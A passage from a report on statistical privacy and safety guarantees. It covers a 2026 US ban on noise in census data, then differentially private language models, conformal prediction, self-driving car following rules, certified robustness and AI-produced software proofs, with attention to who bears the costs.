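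The Bureau can avoid much of the damage by rounding each county's true total directly, which keeps the county's error to 2 people or fewer. That doesn't help people who need totals for areas the Bureau doesn't tabulate. An average congressional district contained about 14,000 inhabited blocks in 2010. If the Bureau rounded each block's population to the nearest 5 and the errors were independent, the district's total would typically be off by about 170 people. In the final tests, the largest error that noise caused in any Alabama district was 163 people.

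Rounding also has no formal guarantee. Suppose three tracts have 7, 22 and 47 children, and the Bureau publishes their exact total of 76. Rounded to the nearest 5, the tracts show 5, 20 and 45, which add up to 70. Each true count can be at most 2 above its rounded value, so the true total can be at most 76. Because the published total is 76, each count must be exactly 2 above its rounded value, and a reader can work out all three. The Bureau could prevent this by rounding the total too, but it would have to look for every such combination across billions of statistics. The Population Reference Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* (2026) notes that agencies have generally combined coarsening methods such as rounding with other techniques and not relied on them as their main protection.

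Noise gives every place a figure with some error, whereas coarsening and suppression give large places nearly exact figures and small ones vague figures or none. APDU points out that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 residents. North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), warns that community-level data may become less detailed, timely and useful. Census Bureau officials accept that the loss of detail will mainly affect small areas and small groups, and say they are looking for ways to meet those communities' needs.

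### Effects through early December 2026

The American Community Survey, an annual survey that provides most local figures on income, housing and health insurance, was the first major product affected. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet set a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. In early September, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, sent the Secretary of Commerce a letter urging a timely release. Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data* (2026) reports 107 signatories, including the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Home Builders and the National Restaurant Association. The National Congress of American Indians and IPUMS, the University of Minnesota data project that Steven Ruggles founded, also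 signed. Both had ties to the earlier campaign against noise in the 2020 census data, but the letter asked only for an end to the delay, not for the return of noise.

The Bureau released the estimates on October 29, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) checked a sample of tables with small counts against the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost detail. That is a better result than Desfontaines predicted in June, warning that future releases would be either useless compared with past ones or incredibly unsafe. But it was an easy test, because the main one-year tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, and a smaller set covers areas with at least 20,000, according to the Census Bureau's release notice (2026).

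The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they cover much smaller places. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward a release in January 2027, but gave no reason for the date. The estimates will still show only part of the effect, since four of their five years of data predate the order. The 2029 file will be the first five-year file without any noisy data.

Accounts conflict about how much data will disappear. Hart was assured at the August conference that the Bureau was not discontinuing any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), citing audience members' notes, reports that the Bureau would withdraw entire data sets. Both accounts could be true if a product survives but loses many of its tables.

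The ban will not affect most economic indicators, which already relied on suppression. The Quarterly Financial Report will go back to suppression, and the Bureau is still looking for a way to replace noise in County Business Patterns, its local counts of businesses and employees.

The Bureau had assumed in its planning for 2030 that it would add noise, so it has had to change its research program. It intends to release demonstration data in mid-2027, and public feedback will inform its decisions in 2028. According to Jarosz and colleagues, these data will include a simulated version of the confidential census file. Outsiders could then measure exactly how much accuracy each method loses, which they could never do with the 2020 system.

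Redistricting data may lose the most. Officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise was from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of adults, and block data for only some areas. The 1980 precedent slightly overstates the potential loss, because swapping left the 1990 redistricting tables unchanged. However, nobody in 1990 was reconstructing records from those tables. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened data unusable. Abowd has a stake in the argument, but his concern is reasonable because states build districts out of blocks and cannot use blocks that the Bureau has merged or left blank.

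A new president could revoke the order before the 2030 count, though by then the Bureau would have spent years designing a census without noise.

### Accuracy and other aims

The ban satisfies some of the people who complained about accuracy. If the Bureau publishes a town's exact population in 2030, the mayor will not have to wonder whether noise pushed it below a funding cutoff. People who study small groups or remote places may lose numbers that were doubtful but at least available. The 2020 data will not improve, because the Bureau is leaving those counts as they are. The order also does not address the undercount, which was a larger error than the noise for reservations as a whole.

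The wish to publish unaltered figures would explain why the order covers swapping as well as differential privacy. An official concerned only with accuracy would have kept every method available and compared them to find the smallest error for each table.

Critics suspect that the administration had other aims, such as making it easier to count or identify noncitizens. Some supporters of a ban did connect it to citizenship. In October 2025, eight months before the order, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the Secretary of Commerce asking the Bureau to abandon differential privacy, republish the 2020 results from the raw data and ask about citizenship in 2030. His letter, included in *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025), also urged the department to "ensure that differential privacy is not used to mask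 citizenship data." Banks partly blamed noise for miscounts of whole states, although the Bureau added no noise to the state totals.

America First Legal, which had challenged differential privacy in the Florida suit, is another link. Its co-founder Stephen Miller is now the White House deputy chief of staff for policy. Other Republicans were pressing for wider changes to the census. WBHM's *Trump official tells census workers Congress has final say over the count* describes proposals from Florida's attorney general to recount parts of some states and adjust the data that guide federal funding. The attorney general had earlier worked on a failed plan to exclude people without legal status from the 2020 counts used to divide House seats.

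Leaked plans for the 2030 census are the most direct evidence that officials have found another use for the order. Jarosz and colleagues report that the plans cite the ban as a reason to stop asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The argument would be that the Bureau should not collect answers it can no longer protect. The plans show how someone in the government hoped to use the order, but not why the department issued it. Bureau officials denied that it had political objectives. The Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, who could have explained the department's reasons, did not attend the August session.

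The claim about noncitizens is also technically weak, because noise never hid anyone's answers from the Bureau. The Bureau keeps the original records, and Title 13 restricts who may see them whether or not the published tables contain noise. The ban would expose noncitizens to outsiders only if the Bureau also published detailed citizenship figures for small areas with too little protection. An exact table showing that none of the six adults on a block was a citizen would identify all six as noncitizens. Under the order as written, the Bureau would have to merge that block with others or withhold the figure, which would make block-level citizenship data less useful for drawing districts.

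Political hostility to the 2020 census therefore probably helped bring about the ban, but the evidence that officials meant the ban to identify noncitizens is circumstantial. An exact citizenship table for census blocks in the 2027 demonstration data would be much stronger evidence of that aim than anything now public.

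## Statistical guarantees for AI models and who pays for them

The 2026 order stopped two federal agencies from adding noise to their statistics but does not apply to companies that train AI models. Google has used differential privacy to limit how much a language model can reveal about any one piece of its training text. Another method, conformal prediction, applies to a finished model's answers and guarantees that a list of possible answers will contain the right one at a chosen rate. Both guarantees can hold even when people in unusual situations get worse results than everyone else.

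### Training with differential privacy

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word of a text. During training, software takes a batch of example texts and calculates, for each example, how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This list of changes is the example's gradient. The software averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch.

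One resident changes a census count by at most 1. A training example has no such natural limit, because an unusual text can have a gradient many times as long as a typical one. The standard method of private training therefore imposes a limit, called C. The software shrinks, or clips, any gradient longer than C to length C, and then adds noise from a bell curve:

parameter change = −η × (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

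where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, B is the number of examples in the batch and η sets the size of the step. The noise for each parameter has a standard deviation of σC. No example can now shift the sum by more than C, so the developer can calculate epsilon from σ, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch.

The developer has to choose epsilon and C. A low C discards much of the information in the gradients, while a high C adds more noise. The developer also decides what counts as one example, which determines how much of a person's data the guarantee covers.

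In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that this method reduces accuracy much more for some groups than for others. In their clearest experiment, they trained a small model to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Early in ordinary training, the average gradients had lengths below 3 for the common digits and 12 for the eights, which were harder to learn. With a clipping threshold C of 1, clipping shortens a gradient of length 3 by two-thirds and one of length 12 by eleven-twelfths.

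A batch of 256 images also contained only 2 or 3 eights, compared with about 28 of each common digit. After clipping, the eights together had roughly a twelfth as much influence as each common digit, but the noise was the same. Noise distorted small census counts more than large ones for the same reason.

| Training method | Accuracy on the rare digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
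| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (epsilon 6.23) | 77% |

Accuracy on the common digit 2 fell only from 99 to 98 percent. Clipping alone or noise alone did little damage. Without clipping, the large gradients from the eights could outweigh the noise, and without noise, the many small clipped steps still added up.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with faces and tweets. A model that classified people by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, and a model that judged the mood of tweets lost more on African-American English. The face result is weaker evidence than the digit result because the 500 darker-skinned faces came from a different photo collection than the 29,500 lighter-skinned ones. Rarity also doesn't fully explain the losses, since in a test on wildlife photos the private model still recognized reptiles well even though they were fairly rare.

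When a model performs poorly on a rare group, the usual remedy is to train it on that group's examples more often. Under differentially private training, each repetition gives those examples more influence on the model and weakens their privacy protection.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in 9 billion. That epsilon is much smaller than the one the census used, but the census guarantee covered a person's record, while VaultGemma's covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), or several hundred words of English.

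A person may appear in many sequences. The software split long documents across several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy as a separate sequence. If a page about Alice appeared seven times, the simple rule for groups raises her epsilon from 2 to 14, and the limit on the ratio of probabilities from about 7 to 1.2 million. As with the census, these worst-case figures greatly exaggerate the typical risk. But nobody can state an epsilon for Alice without knowing how often she appears in the training data.

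Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page states that the privacy guarantee applies to sequences, but it also advertises "custom models that are private by design," which a buyer could easily misread. If a hospital trains VaultGemma further on its patients' records without differential privacy, the guarantee does not cover those records.

The protection seems to work for the text it does cover. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorized text, although every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some.

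Google used enormous batches to limit the damage from noise. The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the batch, so averaging over about 518,000 sequences dilutes it. The model still did much worse than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
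| Likely continuations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Privacy may not account for all of it, since Gemma 3 also had newer training methods. The largest loss was on trivia questions, which depend on facts that may appear only a few times in the training data. The paper does not report results for different groups of people.

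### Whose answers get worse

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) examined the loss of facts more closely by asking models to write encyclopedia articles, splitting the results into separate claims and using another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On 231 science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although its training data predated the articles.

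They then taught GPT-2 made-up facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it learned none. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and its thresholds can't apply directly to VaultGemma, which knows some trivia despite an epsilon of 2, probably partly because it was trained with much larger batches.

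A model that has not learned a fact may generate a false one. Someone who asks about a small town or a rare disease is therefore more likely to get a false answer than someone who asks about a famous city. Ramesh and colleagues measured facts, not groups of people, so harm to small communities is a plausible inference that they did not test.

*SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) does compare groups of people. The researchers trained a language model on hospital notes to predict how long patients would stay, and other models on intensive care and income data, all at an epsilon of 8. Groups whose gradients lost more to clipping tended to have larger prediction errors. Replacing clipping's sharp cutoff with a smooth curve and letting the threshold adjust during training reduced the gaps between groups by up to 87 percent compared with the standard method, at the same epsilon.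 That figure may be misleading because it is based on total errors, which also depend on group size. The result still suggests that part of the gap in errors comes from the developer's design and not from the guarantee itself.

*On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Correcting for the noise in the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes raised training accuracy on the rarest categories by about 8 percent in controlled experiments and 5 percent on real data.

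Such fixes may not be reliable. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested private training on tables and images and found that its effect on fairness varied with the dataset and the measure. With income data, it widened the accuracy gap between men and women, but another performance measure did not show the same harm. Tuning the private training settings did not reliably remove the gaps, and each round of tuning reveals a little more about the data. Theory gives some reason to expect unequal losses to persist. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) derives a larger loss for rare examples than for typical ones, and *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives unequal losses between groups in models far simpler than a language model.

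Some results favor private training. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) gave models pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without. VaultGemma rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 58 percent of pairs, compared with 63 percent for Gemma 3, where 50 percent would be neutral. This advantage did not consistently extend to the text the models wrote, and all the models did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions. The finding is compatible with the others, since noise that keeps a model from learning uncommon facts may also weaken the stereotypes it learns.

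Training a model with privacy guarantees may worsen its output for everyone who uses it. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five language models on three collections of text. Models trained under stronger privacy produced text that was at least 77 percent shorter and 9 percent less grammatical.

The noise added to census data protected the same residents who lived with the altered counts. When a language model is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee protects people whose text is in the training data, but the model's users get the worse answers, and they may have no text in that data.

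### Detecting the cost of private training

A user who gets a false answer can't tell whether the privacy protections caused it, because ordinary models make mistakes too. To find out, an outsider would need a twin model with the same design and data but no clipping or noise, plus test questions sorted by the group or subject they concern. Researchers can run such tests on VaultGemma because Google released its parameters, but it has no exact twin. Gemma 3 has the same number of parameters but was trained with newer methods. The version of Gemma 2 used for comparison has the same training data but twice as many parameters. Google could train a twin, though training VaultGemma took 2,048 specialized chips.

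Outsiders can still judge a model's accuracy more easily than census users could judge the accuracy of block counts. The true population of a block is confidential, but anyone with access to a model can measure its total error on trivia questions, whose answers are public, even if they can't tell how much of that error privacy caused. As of May 2026, Tenorio and colleagues knew of only one public language model that a developer had trained this way from the start, so almost all the outside evidence about such training comes from that one small model.

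The promise itself is harder to check. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes software for clipping, noise and privacy accounting, parts of which Google used for VaultGemma. Anyone can inspect the software, but they would need Google's training records to confirm that it ran as described. An outsider with training and test data labeled by group could also check whether protection is equal in practice. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) argues that protection may be unequal, because a model can fit one group's training examples more closely than another's under the same epsilon. The paper treats this difference as suggestive evidence. The difference does not contradict the formal guarantee, which sets the same upper limit on privacy loss for everyone.

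### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction does not change how a developer trains a model. It needs only a model that rates each possible answer, and some cases with known answers that the developer did not use for training. A hospital might want a list of diagnoses that contains the right one for 90 percent of patients. It could proceed as follows:

1. It collects 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows.
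2. It gives each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. In general, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of patients and α is the accepted error rate.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold.

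If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15 percent. If the model assigns a patient probabilities of 55 percent for flu, 30 percent for COVID-19 and 10 percent for pneumonia, the list includes flu and COVID-19. If it assigns 95 percent to flu, the list includes only flu.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score for their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the correct diagnosis on the list. Even a poor model meets this guarantee, but its lists are too long to be useful.

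The hospital chooses the error rate, the scoring rule and the patients it calibrates on. The guarantee may fail if the hospital later serves different patients or a new disease appears.

### How an average can hide a group

The promised rate, called coverage, is an average over all patients. If 95 percent of patients get lists that are right 92 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent get lists that are right 52 percent of the time, the hospital still meets its target:

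0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 87.4% + 2.6% = 90%.

Among 10,000 patients, the lists would miss the correct diagnosis for 240 of the 500 people in the small group (48 percent) and 760 of the other 9,500 (8 percent). The hospital could still truthfully advertise that its lists include the correct diagnosis for 90 percent of patients.

The hospital can give each group its own guarantee by calibrating separately, but it must record who belongs to which group and have enough cases from each. If it has 1,000 cases and a group makes up 5 percent of them, it must set that group's threshold from 50 cases. The group's actual coverage could then easily be 4 percentage points above or below the target. Mathematicians have proved that the hospital cannot guarantee 90 percent coverage for every individual without extra assumptions about the data.

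Many researchers have treated equal coverage as the standard of fairness for these lists. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal coverage helps the people who use the lists. They recruited 600 participants online and gave each one 50 questions in one of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photo shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, or identifying the emotion in a recorded voice. A quarter of the participants worked without lists. The rest saw lists from one of three methods, all aiming for 90 percent coverage. The researchers compared results across groups of people in the photos, biographies and recordings, not groups of participants.

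The table compares lists that used one threshold for everybody with lists that used a separate one for each group. The last column compares how much the lists improved the odds of a correct answer for the group that benefited most and the group that benefited least. A ratio of 1 would mean every group benefited equally.

| Task | Coverage gap, in points (one threshold → separate) | Gap in average list length (one → separate) | Ratio of benefits (one → separate) |
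|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, by age group | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. The model was less accurate on some groups, so it had to list more answers to reach 90 percent coverage for them, and longer lists helped people less. In the photo task, compared with no help, separate thresholds raised the odds of a correct answer by 37 percent for younger people and lowered them by 9 percent for older people, though that drop could be due to chance.

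Cresswell and colleagues recommend making lists equally long for every group, or giving each group the same share of lists with only one answer. They base this on a correlation across their experiments and did not separately test lists designed that way. One of their results fits this advice poorly. The third method, which aims for a set average length, produced biography lists that differed in average length by only 0.01 between women and men, yet it improved the odds by 91 percent for women and 42 percent for men.

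Lists of equal length will also miss the right answer more often for the harder group. This may be acceptable if the user can reject the list and think again, but it is dangerous if a doctor uses the list to rule out illnesses. The participants were online volunteers, not doctors, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a clinic would gain or lose either way.

### Language models and the limits of detection

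A chatbot can't easily list every acceptable essay. Cresswell and colleagues cite Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 adaptation of conformal prediction to language, which splits an answer into separate claims and removes the least certain ones so that everything left is correct in a chosen share of answers. That share is also an average, so users asking about a subject on which the model is less accurate might get more false claims than it suggests. A separate threshold for that subject might leave them with a very short answer or none. Cresswell and colleagues warn that other uses of conformal prediction may share the unfairness they found, but they tested only choices among fixed answers.

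A patient who learns that the right diagnosis was missing from their list has seen one error, which a 90 percent guarantee allows, and can't tell from it whether their group's rate is 92 percent or 52 percent. An outsider could tell with the lists, the eventual diagnoses and the patients' group membership. About 20 cases from the small group would be enough to detect a rate of 52 percent, since about 10 lists would lack the right diagnosis instead of the expected 2. Detecting a rate of 85 percent would take about 300 cases. The hospital may hold all of these records, but privacy rules may prevent it from sharing them.

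Unequal benefits to the people who use the lists are harder to detect, because measuring them requires a comparison with people who worked without lists. A hospital that gives the lists to every doctor at once has no such comparison, even if it records every diagnosis. Even with 30,000 answers, Cresswell and colleagues could not distinguish some of the differences between groups from chance.

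## Guarantees proved against a specification and who pays for them

Private training and conformal prediction limit how likely something is to go wrong. Engineers can also try to prove that a system will meet a written specification every time. To write the specification, somebody has to replace a vague aim, such as keeping a safe distance, with exact definitions and numbers. The people affected by the system may disagree about both.

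### How far a self-driving car must stay back

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out driving rules that a car can provably follow, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and wanted proofs because road tests would take too long. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show by testing that a car is a thousand times safer, its maker would have to drive about 30 billion test miles, and start again after every software change.

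No car can avoid every crash, since one that is boxed in on a highway can't stop the cars around it from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that a car never causes a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, explains that the car is not responsible if another driver cuts in recklessly or a comet hits the road. The car has met its specification even if people are hurt in such a crash.

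The first rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment, and then it brakes too. The gap has to be at least

gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the least braking it will then apply, and b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

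Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, or about 45 miles per hour. If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second, it covers 10.25 meters and reaches 21 meters per second before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 meters to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 meters. The gap must therefore be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the required gap falls to 22 meters.

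| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 27.0 m |
| No limit (it stops instantly) | 65.4 m | 47.0 m |

The proof works for any of these values because the rear car must respond as the formula assumes whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum, and the formula leaves it just enough room to avoid a collision. But the proof fails if its assumptions are wrong. If the rear car follows at 22 meters and a wet road lets it brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it will hit the stopped car at about 12 meters per second, or 27 miles per hour.

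A longer gap delays other people on the road. If every car in a lane were 5 meters long and kept exactly the required distance, about 2,670 cars an hour could pass with the 22-meter gap and 1,590 with the 40-meter one. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car meant to be safe anywhere in the world would have to allow for the strongest brakes of any vehicle on any road. It would follow so far back that it would slow traffic and probably annoy other drivers. A shorter gap leaves less margin for the people in both cars, and those in front may not know what assumptions determine the gap behind them. Harder braking is also less comfortable for passengers and can waste fuel.

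Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulation to set the values. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for automated driving, lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake, but doesn't set the numbers.

Researchers have studied the effect on overall traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) cites an analysis that compares traffic flow under RSS with human driving for various parameter values. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the formula to other braking patterns, with the stated aim of eliminating accidents without reducing traffic flow. But total flow doesn't show who is delayed, and a delay that is trivial for a commuter could matter a great deal to a patient in an ambulance.

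### Small changes to a picture

A self-driving car also has to recognize what is in front of it. Someone can make an image classifier give the wrong answer with high confidence by changing a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given picture.

One widely used method, randomized smoothing, adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, has a classifier label each copy, and picks the most common label. A small change to the original picture barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the result if the most common label has a large enough lead. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) recounts that researchers first proved this using techniques from differential privacy, with a small change to the picture in place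 of a change to one person's record.

The certified radius is the largest change that the proof covers:

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the winner's share of the vote, p_B is the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the labels split 84 to 16 percent, the radius is about 0.5. The software has to estimate the shares from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

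To measure a change, the software squares the change in every color value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of test images, each have 3,072 color values between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.5 covers changing a single value by half its range, or all of them by 0.9 percent of the range. Brightening the whole picture by 10 percent of the range is a change of 5.5, or 11 times the radius. The proof doesn't cover that change, even though a person would still recognize the picture easily.

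The developer chooses how much noise to add. More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate, and the loss is very uneven. Mohapatra and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise:

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Average radius of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.56 |
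| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 |

For an ordinary classifier in the same study, accuracy ranged from 78 to 96 percent. The noisiest classifier misread nearly four out of five pictures in its worst class, yet a buyer who compared only the last column would think it was the best. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that smoothing can shrink the region of possible pictures that receive a particular label. If a class occupies a small region surrounded by others, noise pushes many copies of its pictures across the border, where they count as votes for another label.

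Later research found similar gaps. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, counted the pictures that a classifier labeled correctly and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ at 0.5, the share was 41.4 percent overall but only 14 percent in the worst class. They then retrained the classifier with extra weight on the mix-ups between classes that contributed most to the worst class's errors. This raised the worst class to 20 percent and left the overall figure almost unchanged, at 41.2 percent. With 50 test pictures per class, that is a gain of only three pictures, but the worst class also improved in nearly all their other tests. At least part of the gap therefore comes from how developers train the classifier, and they can reduce it without giving up the guarantee.

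In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated certified scores for each class in 22 classifiers trained to resist such attacks. Cats were the weakest class in 76 percent of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, and classifiers that were more robust on average tended to have larger gaps between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) had already reported high error rates for cats and dogs and low ones for cars and ships under randomized smoothing.

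These classes are kinds of objects, so the studies don't show that any group of people has been treated worse. But Shah and colleagues warn that a car's vision system might look robust overall while having almost no robustness in recognizing pedestrians. Pedestrians would then bear the risk hidden by the average guarantee that the carmaker advertised.

### Proofs that software won't crash

Programmers can often state what they want from software more exactly than what they want from a driver or a classifier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs share. Such proofs used to take experts years.

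Fuzz tests feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that the library would handle every input below a size limit without failing, not just those already tried. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. While working on them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

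Nobody can read 180 million lines of proof, but nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small program, which is itself verified, checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid. If an AI model invents a false step, the checker sends it back to try again. The people who rely on the proof still have to understand what it covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the scope:

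| The proofs cover | They leave out |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger files |
| 239 entry points that the tests use | Code that those tests never reach |
| Code compiled for RISC-V chips, in a model of Linux | The same library compiled for most laptops |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed checks | Wrong answers that cause no failure |

The size limit still leaves far more possible inputs than anyone could test. But some bugs appear only in large files. For example, a program that stores a file's length as a 32-bit number can count to about 4.3 billion bytes before the number wraps around to zero. If that causes a memory error, the error will never occur with a file under 64 megabytes, so the proof would be correct even though the program has the bug. An attacker could trigger it by sending a large enough file. An application could prevent this by refusing files above the limit,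 but then people who work with long videos or detailed medical scans couldn't use it.

The choice of chip may be a temporary limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips but much more common. Leip works for Zellic, one of the two companies behind the proof.

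The last row of the table describes the most serious limit. A library that accepts an expired password without crashing meets a specification that only rules out crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break the unwritten rules of how a program should behave and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before a proof can rule out such bugs. Engineers have already done this for some software. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that choosing the specification and the model becomes the bottleneck as AI makes proofs cheaper. Their employer sells verification services, but the no-crash proofs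 support their point.

Unlike noise in census data, a proof about software doesn't make the results less accurate. The burden is mostly the work of producing the proof and keeping it up to date, because a proof about compiled code may no longer apply after the next release. For open-source libraries, some of that work could fall on volunteers. Libraries without good tests may also have to wait longer for proofs, because someone would first have to write a specification for them.

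### Proofs about an AI system and its surroundings

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to an AI system's effects on the world. Suppose an AI system runs a power grid, and its specification requires the chance of a grid-wide blackout in any year to stay below 1 in 1,000. The verifier would have to prove this from a world model that covers weather, demand, equipment failures and the system's own decisions.

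Even this short specification involves disputed choices. The system could prevent grid-wide blackouts, and so meet its specification, by cutting off the same rural district whenever power runs short. The people in that district would lose power so that everyone else could keep it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, which helps when experts disagree. Say one model puts the chance of a blackout at 1 in 2,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100. If the limit has to hold in both models, the system fails. If engineers instead take an average and give the pessimistic model a weight of 5 percent, the result is

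0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000975,

which is just under the limit, so the system passes. The weight matters as much here as epsilon did in the census, and it would be just as easy to mistake for a technical detail.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who favor formal methods, argued in 2017 that checking whether a driving simulator matches reality is as hard as checking the car. A simulator may predict accidents accurately for one version of the driving software. If a new version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not include their reaction.

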